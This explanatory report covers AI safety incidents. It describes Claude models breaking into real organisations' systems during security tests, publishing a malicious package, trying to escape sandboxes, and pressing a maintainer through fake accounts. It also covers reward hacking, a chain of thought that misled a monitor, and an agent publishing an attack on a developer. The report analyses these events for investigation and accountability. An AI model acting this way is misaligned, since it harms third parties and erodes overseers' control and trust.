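The researchers concluded that Kimi was avoiding effort. To find out whether it knew the user would disapprove, they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew this should choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut, but Kimi didn't. This is only weak evidence that Kimi saw nothing wrong with the shortcut. It might instead have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take the shortcut but not to hide it.

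## Did Claude attack real systems because of its instructions or its training?

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test set-up, in which the models were wrongly told that they had no internet access. Six weeks later, after rerunning the models on edited transcripts, it judged their behaviour misaligned. The experiments suggest that the set-up misled the models, but also that their training had left them too willing to carry on. Claude Mythos 5 was much more willing than the other models.

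### The first explanation

In a capture-the-flag test, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described six runs of such tests in which models had reached real systems. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

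Three models were involved:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- An unreleased research model broke into another company's system, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

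Early on, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet and wrote that publishing the package would in that case be "NOT okay". It later decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that no model had pursued a goal of its own, and that the prompts had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It was also encouraged that the newest model had stopped.

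The second account, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), appeared on September 9. It added a fourth incident and named two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (continuing with a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also regretted having relied on Claude's own statements to make strong claims about what it believed.

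### The same evidence without the history

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classed 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5's chain of thought clearly treated only three outputs, about 1% of its actions, as signs of a real system. It treated the output as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

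The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the context. Some of the difference may come from asking the question, since nobody asked Mythos 5 to choose during the original run. But even when the model did take a position, it chose "simulated" about 98% of the time.

The fresh copies also saw the outputs without the original prompt. That prompt gave Mythos 5 good reason to doubt at first that the internet was real, but not to keep doubting it for almost 1,900 actions. Suppose the prompt makes the odds of a real internet 1 to 1,000, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent signs, the odds are about even. A good simulation would produce many such signs together, so in practice each would count for less. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even while doing things an exercise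 was unlikely to require, such as looking for cryptocurrency.

Mythos 5's answers also changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and almost zero by the time the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. It rose again to about 40% after software condensed the history a second time to save space.

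Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise that operators wouldn't read the reply, and in 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

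### Editing the evidence

To find out whether these beliefs affected the model's actions, Anthropic edited the transcript at two early points and let Mythos 5 continue for five turns. At the second point, the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added realistic details, such as genuine certificate information, the model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The share of runs in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

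Anthropic then added a line that clearly stated the server was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan in these runs, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

The two results together suggest that Mythos 5 was reckless, in that it avoided a target it knew was real but was willing to attack one that might be. Making it less certain didn't reduce the attacks, although it should have if the model had simply been mistaken. The unambiguous line did matter, which it shouldn't have if the model hadn't cared at all whether the systems were real.

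However, the realistic details may not have changed Mythos 5's beliefs much. When Anthropic asked it at the end of these runs whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of runs with the added details and 10% without them, and the error bars overlapped. It may have mentioned the possibility without taking it seriously, so these edits don't rule out a mistaken belief.

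The unambiguous line has a different weakness. Network software doesn't normally report that a server is "not an emulated service", so the model may have read the line as a warning to stop.

The edits to the Mythos 5 transcript also left the original prompt in place, so they don't show how often the model would have attacked real systems if the prompt had told it the truth from the start. Anthropic acknowledged in July that a truthful prompt might have changed the model's behaviour, and that clear limits on the exercise would probably have kept the model off the internet.

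### The effect of the model's own earlier steps

Anthropic also inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The wording stayed the same, but its position varied:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Immediately before the model's next step | 90% |

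Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity overrides an instruction, and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents. Alternatively, any text after the reminder might weaken it. Placing unrelated text of the same length between the reminder and the next step would help separate the two explanations. In either case, stating the rules once at the start of a long run may not be enough.

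The replays also began from a transcript that contained the model's earlier decisions, and Anthropic cautions that some of the misbehaviour may be a continuation of them. That makes the transcript an important cause of each later step, but Mythos 5 had written much of it.

The model's reasoning misled another model too. Anthropic gave the transcript to a monitoring system based on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

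### What stopped the other models

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When Anthropic questioned it during the attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time, but also that it had permission 75% of the time. It had assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. Anthropic replayed the attack with different information added:

| Information added | Any contact with the real company's system | Changes, scans or attempts to get past a login |
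|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a business registered years ago | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's message forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made little difference, as expected, because Opus 4.7 had already identified it as real. Evidence about permission made a large difference, which suggests that a mistaken belief about permission contributed to the attack. But the weights also contributed, because the model seldom checked that belief. Only 1.5% of replays included any questioning of who owned the system or had authorised the attack. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always conceded that it had none.

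The research model used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real, but reached the wrong answer. It later stopped its attack, and Anthropic cited that decision in July as a hopeful sign. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original decision may have been lucky, although a model with a low chance of stopping at each point could still stop eventually.

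Replacing the real company's name with a fictional one lowered the rate of stopping to zero, so the model's few decisions to stop depended on evidence that the company was real. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real raised the rate to 100%.

The research model had begun searching elsewhere after its intended target shut down. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that the target was gone. In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but faulty test software prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run, but also broke into another party's machine. The lack of a working way to quit therefore helped cause some of the harm, though it doesn't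 excuse attacking someone else's system.

### The same situation with different weights

To test the weights, Anthropic gave other models the same transcripts up to a point just before the original model did something harmful. The table shows approximately how often each model held back on its next turn:

| Transcript | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
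| Research model | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Since the context was the same in each row, the differences within a row come from the weights. Mythos 5.1 held back far more often than the original models in all three cases, while Opus 5 did so in only two. But Anthropic had chosen these points because the original model had gone wrong there, so that model would tend to look worse than the others even if all were equally reckless overall.

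A second test avoided most of this problem by running the task from the start. An automated auditor simulated a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5's rate was unusually high, and newer models did not always behave better.

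The auditor tried to bring out bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. It also reacted to each model, so the models didn't all receive the same context. Whenever a model decided that it was in a simulation, it was right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying that the environment was simulated. They reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and acted harmfully less often when they did reach it.

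Mythos 5 also tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs on simulated coding tasks, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as its worst production model across all the replications, but it reports a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 on this test, at 70%.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Mild forms of it, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training. If the rewards had reinforced the habit, the rate should have risen. It is unclear how closely these mild forms are related to the reasoning in the incident.

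In a few training tasks, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by correctly noting that a website was simulated. Anthropic suggests that so much training on simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would help explain why the models mistook the real internet for a simulation, but not why they considered harmful actions acceptable when they couldn't confirm they were in one.

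Biased reasoning alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 stood out. In 60 simulated runs per model, scored for bias from 1 (least) to 10 (most), Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older Claude models averaged about 4.5 to 5.9, although Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4. Opus 4.6 was among the most biased on this test, but it took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often as Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag simulation.

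The best evidence about training comes from tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In one type, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. The released version's training also included new penalties for asking unnecessary questions, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks.

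A later experiment started from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning, with an average bias score of about 5.2. Further training with a wider range of these tasks reduced the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This shows that different training would have made the weights less prone to biased reasoning, but not where the habit came from. Similarly, filling the gap in Claude 4's safety training didn't show what had led it to blackmail engineers.

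Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to earn rewards without doing what the developer intended. When it trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, the model carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models tested did so. Reward hacking can therefore make a model more disposed to carry out such attacks, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did so in Mythos 5.

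### Outside investigations

Anthropic acknowledges limits to its evidence. It used language models to classify most of the outputs and couldn't check them all by hand, so it is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the exact rates. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They found no attempt to conceal the actions and no goal beyond the assigned task, so "misaligned" here means that the model pursued its task recklessly.

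The evaluation group METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate from that investigation and is based only on an August report by Anthropic.

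The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a study of Mythos 5, prompted by a separate incident in its own tests, where it had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). This kind of behaviour therefore does not require an accidental internet connection.

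The context also contributed here. Cyber Daily reports that AISI mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers also hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because they hadn't realised that models with alignment training would need that instruction.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is strong evidence against an innocent mistake, although a model may not consider whether it would harm real people until someone asks.

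The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, so the cause can't be something unique to Anthropic's training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Anthropic's July account had instead placed less blame on alignment because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation.

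XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested. More simulations may not settle this, because recognising a test could make one model more careful but lead another to treat an attack as acceptable.

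## What should an incident report record, and what have company explanations left out?

Anthropic could replay its models' attacks because it had saved the transcripts and still had the weights. People outside a company usually have neither, so they depend on what it records and publishes. To separate the effects of weights and context, they need the full context, the exact model version and a count of how often the behaviour recurs. EU rules call for developers to provide some of this information, while California's law calls for almost none of it. Most of it is also missing from the public accounts of two well-known cases, one involving xAI's chatbot Grok and the other an agent that published an attack on a software developer.

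### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's incident into three groups. The builder example would fit them like this:

| Group | What it covers | In the builder example | Records that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The operator's line about controversies, and weak training on unverified accusations | System prompt, training documentation, change logs, scaffolding logs |
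| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in a particular case | The false forum post | User's messages, retrieved pages, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Visible faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Reporting an accusation as a conviction | Chain of thought, replies and actions |

Scaffolding is the software that assembles a model's input and passes its output to tools. Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain, as a result of factors in the other two groups. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people. System factors include both training and the system prompt, so a report that attributes an incident to "the system" still has to specify whether the fault was in the weights or the context.

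Even good records often identify possible causes without establishing the actual one. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's change log would have listed several changes to training, but the company suspected that they had caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

Missing records can leave the most important question about an incident unanswered. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken these instructions for a trusted request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They recommend examining the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after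 the repair.

They don't expect companies to publish all of this. An incident report would give the exact model version, details of the tools, settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is), and logs with private information removed. The developer would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask for them. But in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing, so the context may already be gone if a victim complains after six weeks.

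### What the EU and California ask for

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which enforces these rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act requires only "relevant information". A voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, lists the details to report. The Commission's reporting template follows the same list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

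California's list is much shorter. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

| Record | Ezell and colleagues' proposal | EU Code of Practice | California statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Redacted in the report, complete in storage | Covered by "the inputs used" | Not required |
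| Retrieved material | Redacted in the report, complete in storage | Not named, but probably an input | Not required |
| Model version | Exact version | Relevant version | Not required |
| Temperature and random seed | Included unless sensitive | Not named | Not required |
| Cause | Three groups of factors | Root cause analysis | Not required |

A developer could probably satisfy the Code by describing the inputs instead of supplying their full text, and the Code doesn't call for reruns or rates. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and may omit the root cause analysis. The final report must include it and is due within 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident. Developers keep the information they gather for at least five years, but ordinary logs may expire before they learn that anything went wrong. The Code states that such information can be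 lost or overwritten, and calls for developers to start tracking it before an incident occurs.

Many harmful outputs don't have to be reported. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). California's definition includes deaths and injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights, and harm from catastrophic risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A false accusation against a builder would not meet any of these California criteria, and it's unclear whether it would meet the EU definition.

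The EU reporting threshold is also uncertain for larger incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

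The public may not see the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. For now, outsiders mostly rely on what companies choose to publish.

### xAI's explanations for Grok

Grok produced a series of offensive replies on the social network X in 2025, before either reporting duty applied. In May, it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball salaries or the name of a streaming service. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

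A changed prompt is a plausible explanation, since the same topic appeared in answers to unrelated questions. CNBC reproduced the replies, which shows that the behaviour was repeatable but not what caused it.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. An update on the night of July 7 had unexpectedly added old instructions to Grok's context, where they stayed for 16 hours. After "multiple ablations and experiments", xAI blamed three passages in those instructions. The passages directed Grok to be blunt and unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. xAI said these lines made Grok reinforce hateful posts in the same thread.

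xAI emphasised that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", in words quoted by TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025). This may well be true of the code change, which could add text to the context without altering the weights. But it doesn't follow that the weights played no part in the replies. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitic content must have come from elsewhere in the context or from training. xAI also acknowledged that the passages led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances. How easily an instruction can do that depends on the weights.

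The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, with no earlier bigoted post in the thread. This is good evidence that echoing users doesn't explain every reply. The old instructions could still have contributed, because the line about being engaging could have had an effect without a hateful post to copy.

Another possible cause in the context was an earlier change to Grok's public instructions. Over the July 4 weekend, before the faulty update, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes an expert who said that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses, and who also pointed to Grok's training on X posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific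 behavior"* reports that xAI's revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them. If the antisemitic replies stopped after that revision, the instruction was probably not enough to cause them by itself, though xAI had changed other instructions too.

The model version was also in doubt. The computer scientist Talia Ringer thought the July update was probably a "soft launch" of the next model, Grok 4, and that a proper fix would probably require retraining, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Czopek identifies the model as Grok 3. A log of the exact version behind each reply would have shown which model produced it.

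Grok 4 had a related problem soon after its release. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" on July 8. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account and its change to the prompt, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The information came from retrieved context, but an earlier version of Grok had helped to create it. A later model trained on the same pages may give the same answer without searching, and the information would then come from its weights.

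Grok 4 also searched for Elon Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions and should align itself with the company. The search results were part of the context, but the model's decision to search depended on its weights. xAI changed the prompt, and The Decoder reports that the company also intended to correct the behaviour in the model. A prompt change can therefore suppress a behaviour that comes partly from training, so its success doesn't prove that the original prompt was at fault.

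These runs would have tested xAI's explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Reported evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May: a changed prompt introduced the topic | Ask the same unrelated questions with and without the change | CNBC reproduced the replies |
| July: old instructions caused the replies | Remove each passage separately, then all three | xAI named the passages but gave no rates |
| July: Grok echoed users | Use the same question after hateful posts, neutral posts and no posts | Johnston's counterexample |
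| July: the fault was independent of the model | Give other models the same context | No comparison |
| Grok 4: a search supplied the meme | Ask for its surname with search on, with search off, and with the meme removed from the results | xAI described the search but gave no rates |

Investigators should also test the July causes in combination. Including or leaving out each of the old instructions, the public line about political incorrectness and the hateful posts gives eight versions of the context. With 200 runs of each version, sampling error on the difference between any two would be at most about 10 percentage points. As another check, xAI could count harmful replies in its logs from before and after the July 7 update.

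### The agent that attacked a developer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's personality file, which contained standing instructions for its behavior.

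The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back when necessary and not "stand down" when it was right. It also contained an instruction not to be an "asshole", and no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh found no sign of jailbreaking, meaning text designed to get around a model's safety training. The file may well have made the agent more combative, but the model still had to go from those instructions to researching and publishing a personal attack. The operator's short messages may have contributed too. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

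The agent could also edit its personality file. The operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others resemble AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others. If the agent wrote "Don't stand down", an investigator would need to find out what it had been reading at the time. It had spent some of its early days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and might have picked up the attitude there.

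Tracing the attack to one model's weights is even harder, because the operator switched between several providers' models so that no company could see everything the agent did. One model may have written a line in the file and another may have acted on it weeks later. Without a log of which model ran at each step, nobody can tell whose weights produced the attack. Each provider would have only part of the record and might not know that it had an incident to report.

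Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity and posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But he had no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on the software site GitHub, and he notes that the operator could have invented the personality file. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints his post without adding logs or a model version.

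Outsiders could still test part of the story. In a simulated environment, they could give several models the rejected code change, Shambaugh's comments, and one of three personality files: the published one, the software's default, or the published one without the two lines of uncertain origin. They could then count how often each model prepared a personal attack with each file. Shambaugh reports no such tests, and their results would be approximate because the agent's memory and full history are missing.

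He argues that the exact scenario doesn't matter, since personalised harassment is now easy whether an operator or an agent starts it. That is a reasonable view for potential victims, but a developer deciding whether to retrain a model, or an operator deciding whether to rewrite a file, needs to know which change would prevent another attack.

### A procedure for investigators

An investigation that can separate weights from context needs seven steps:

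1. Save the exact context in the order the model received it, including retrieved pages, tool results, memory files and the model's own earlier steps. Save the model version and settings as well.
2. Record who wrote each part and when. For text that a model wrote, record which model.
3. Rerun the model from the start many times and count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Remove or replace suspected parts of the context, first separately and then together.
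5. Keep the context fixed and swap the model, preferably for a version from just before or after one change in training.
6. Check closed-book behaviour by asking for the same information without the retrieved material.
7. State what was not tested, and why.

The saved context has to be the exact text the model received. A published system prompt may not be enough. Grok's update, for example, added instructions that xAI hadn't intended to include. A link to a web page isn't enough either, because the page may change.

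When investigators rerun an agent, they need to simulate its tools, because a rerun with real tools might publish another attack. They can replay the saved tool results as long as the agent takes the same actions. Once it does something different, the simulation has to produce new results.

Detecting rare behaviours takes many runs. If an agent attacks someone in 1 of every 1,000 runs, an investigator who runs it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no attack, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Seeing none in 100 runs rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. A small test could therefore miss a problem that is serious for a company with millions of users.

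The last step takes the least work, and it would have improved xAI's July explanation. xAI could have written that it had tested the three passages on Grok but not on other models. Readers would then have known that "independent of the underlying language model" described the code change, not the cause of the replies.

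## Who is responsible when the output needed both?

An investigation can show which changes would have prevented a harmful output, but not who should have made them. In the builder example, the author of the forum post, the operator and the developer could each have prevented most of the false accusations. Whether they are responsible also depends on what they controlled, what they could foresee and what the law required of them. Courts have rarely excused a company merely because its AI found a statement elsewhere or made it up. They disagree more about whether the company must also have been careless to be liable.

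### What each party controlled

| Party | What they controlled | What they could foresee in the builder example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing before release, guidance for operators | The model would sometimes repeat unverified accusations, though not whom they would harm |
| Operator | Choice of model, system prompt, sources, filters | A search about a small business might return an unreliable forum post |
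| Author of the page | The text of the post | People would read it and might believe it |
| Attacker, if there was one | Planted text or hidden instructions | The accusation, which was the aim |
| User | The question, any pasted files, and what happened to the answer afterwards | Very little, unless there was a reason to doubt the answer |

The forum post caused the accusation, as a developer might argue, but so did the model's lack of caution. Developers offer models for use with web search, so they can expect the models to read false pages. They have a better defence if the page would have fooled a careful person, as a convincing forgery of a court record might. A fair assessment compares the model with one trained by methods that were known and affordable at the time, not with a perfect one.

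The operator is partly responsible even if the model's weights contributed to the output. Most operators can't retrain a model, but this one chose the model, allowed forum posts as a source and wrote the line about controversies. An operator who knows that a model is easily misled has more reason to check the model's sources.

An attacker's guilt doesn't excuse others who knew about such attacks and could have guarded against them. The user is usually the least responsible, but that changes if the user publishes the answer. According to the think tank AEI (2025), someone defamed by a chatbot is more likely to win a lawsuit against a newspaper that repeats the claim than against the chatbot's maker.

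### When either page would have been enough

Under the usual legal test of causation, the but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails in cases of overdetermination. If the assistant read a forum post and a blog, and either alone would have led it to make the same accusation, neither page passes the test, because the other would have been enough.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by allowing other facts to change first. Their degree of responsibility is:

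degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

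For the two pages, an investigator has to remove the blog before the post becomes decisive. This is one change, so the post's degree is 1/2, and the same is true of the blog. With five independent pages, each would have a degree of 1/5. But the answer depends on how the pages are related:

| Situation | Post | Blog |
|---|---|---|
| The authors wrote independently, and the assistant read both pages | 1/2 | 1/2 |
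| The blog copied the post and would not otherwise have made the accusation | 1 | 1/2 |
| The assistant stopped after the post, but would otherwise have read the blog | 1/2 | 0 |
| The assistant needed both pages before making the accusation | 1 | 1 |

In the copying case, neither page would have contained the accusation if the post's author had never written it. An investigator who deletes only the post from the saved context would miss this, because the blog's copy is still there.

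These degrees are not percentages of the blame, since several causes can each have a degree of 1. If the accusation also needed the operator's line and the model's lack of caution, each has a degree of 1 in all four situations. The degrees also depend on what counts as a single cause. If an attacker puts the same lie on five websites, each page has a degree of only 1/5, but the decision to run the campaign has a degree of 1.

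The formula assumes that the same causes always produce the same outcome, so for a language model the investigator has to treat the random choice of tokens as fixed. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this approach with the NESS test from legal theory, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Both pages count as causes under this test because either one completes such a set.

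Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death in their sense, but not to blame if nobody could have known about the side effect. Suppose the operator reasonably expected its line to be decisive for a false accusation in 1 of every 100 searches. The operator's degree of blame would then be 0.01 for each search. If complaints showed that the true figure was 30 in 100 and the operator kept the line, its degree of blame would rise to 0.30, even though the line's effect had not changed.

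Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so their numbers aren't enough to determine moral or legal responsibility. But the difference between causing a harm and being able to foresee it matters in many of the court cases.

### German rulings on AI search

Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) concerns a publisher's complaint about an AI Overview, an AI-generated summary that Google shows above search results. When users searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the overview stated that the company was known for dubious practices and described subscription traps. Its main cited source, a law firm's article about other companies, never mentioned the publisher.

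On May 28, 2026, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims. It treated the overview as Google's own statement, partly because the AI had evaluated the sources and written its own answer, but mainly because some claims appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the overview with those pages, and the publisher couldn't sue their authors for claims they had never made.

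The court in effect used corroborative attribution, since it checked whether the sources supported the output. It didn't need to know whether the AI had misread a page or drawn on its training. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court also found that removing one answer was not enough, because the AI could produce similar text again. The judgment was not final when DW's Richard Connor reported on it, and Google said it would appeal.

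Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, reached a different result in a trademark case. Google's AI had listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes, with links to their sellers. The court refused to grant the perfume company an injunction. It found that users would recognise the answers as a new format for search results, and that Google did not control their content. In its view, the content depended exclusively on which third-party information matched the query, according to patterns the AI had recognised.

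Each court emphasised a different half of the process. Google's AI would have listed different perfumes if it had used different web pages, but its weights help determine how it turns those pages into an answer. The Berlin court's "exclusively" goes too far because the patterns it mentioned are partly in the weights. The two results may still be compatible. Under trademark law, the question is whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and SKW Schwarz notes that the perfume answers largely matched the ordinary search results.

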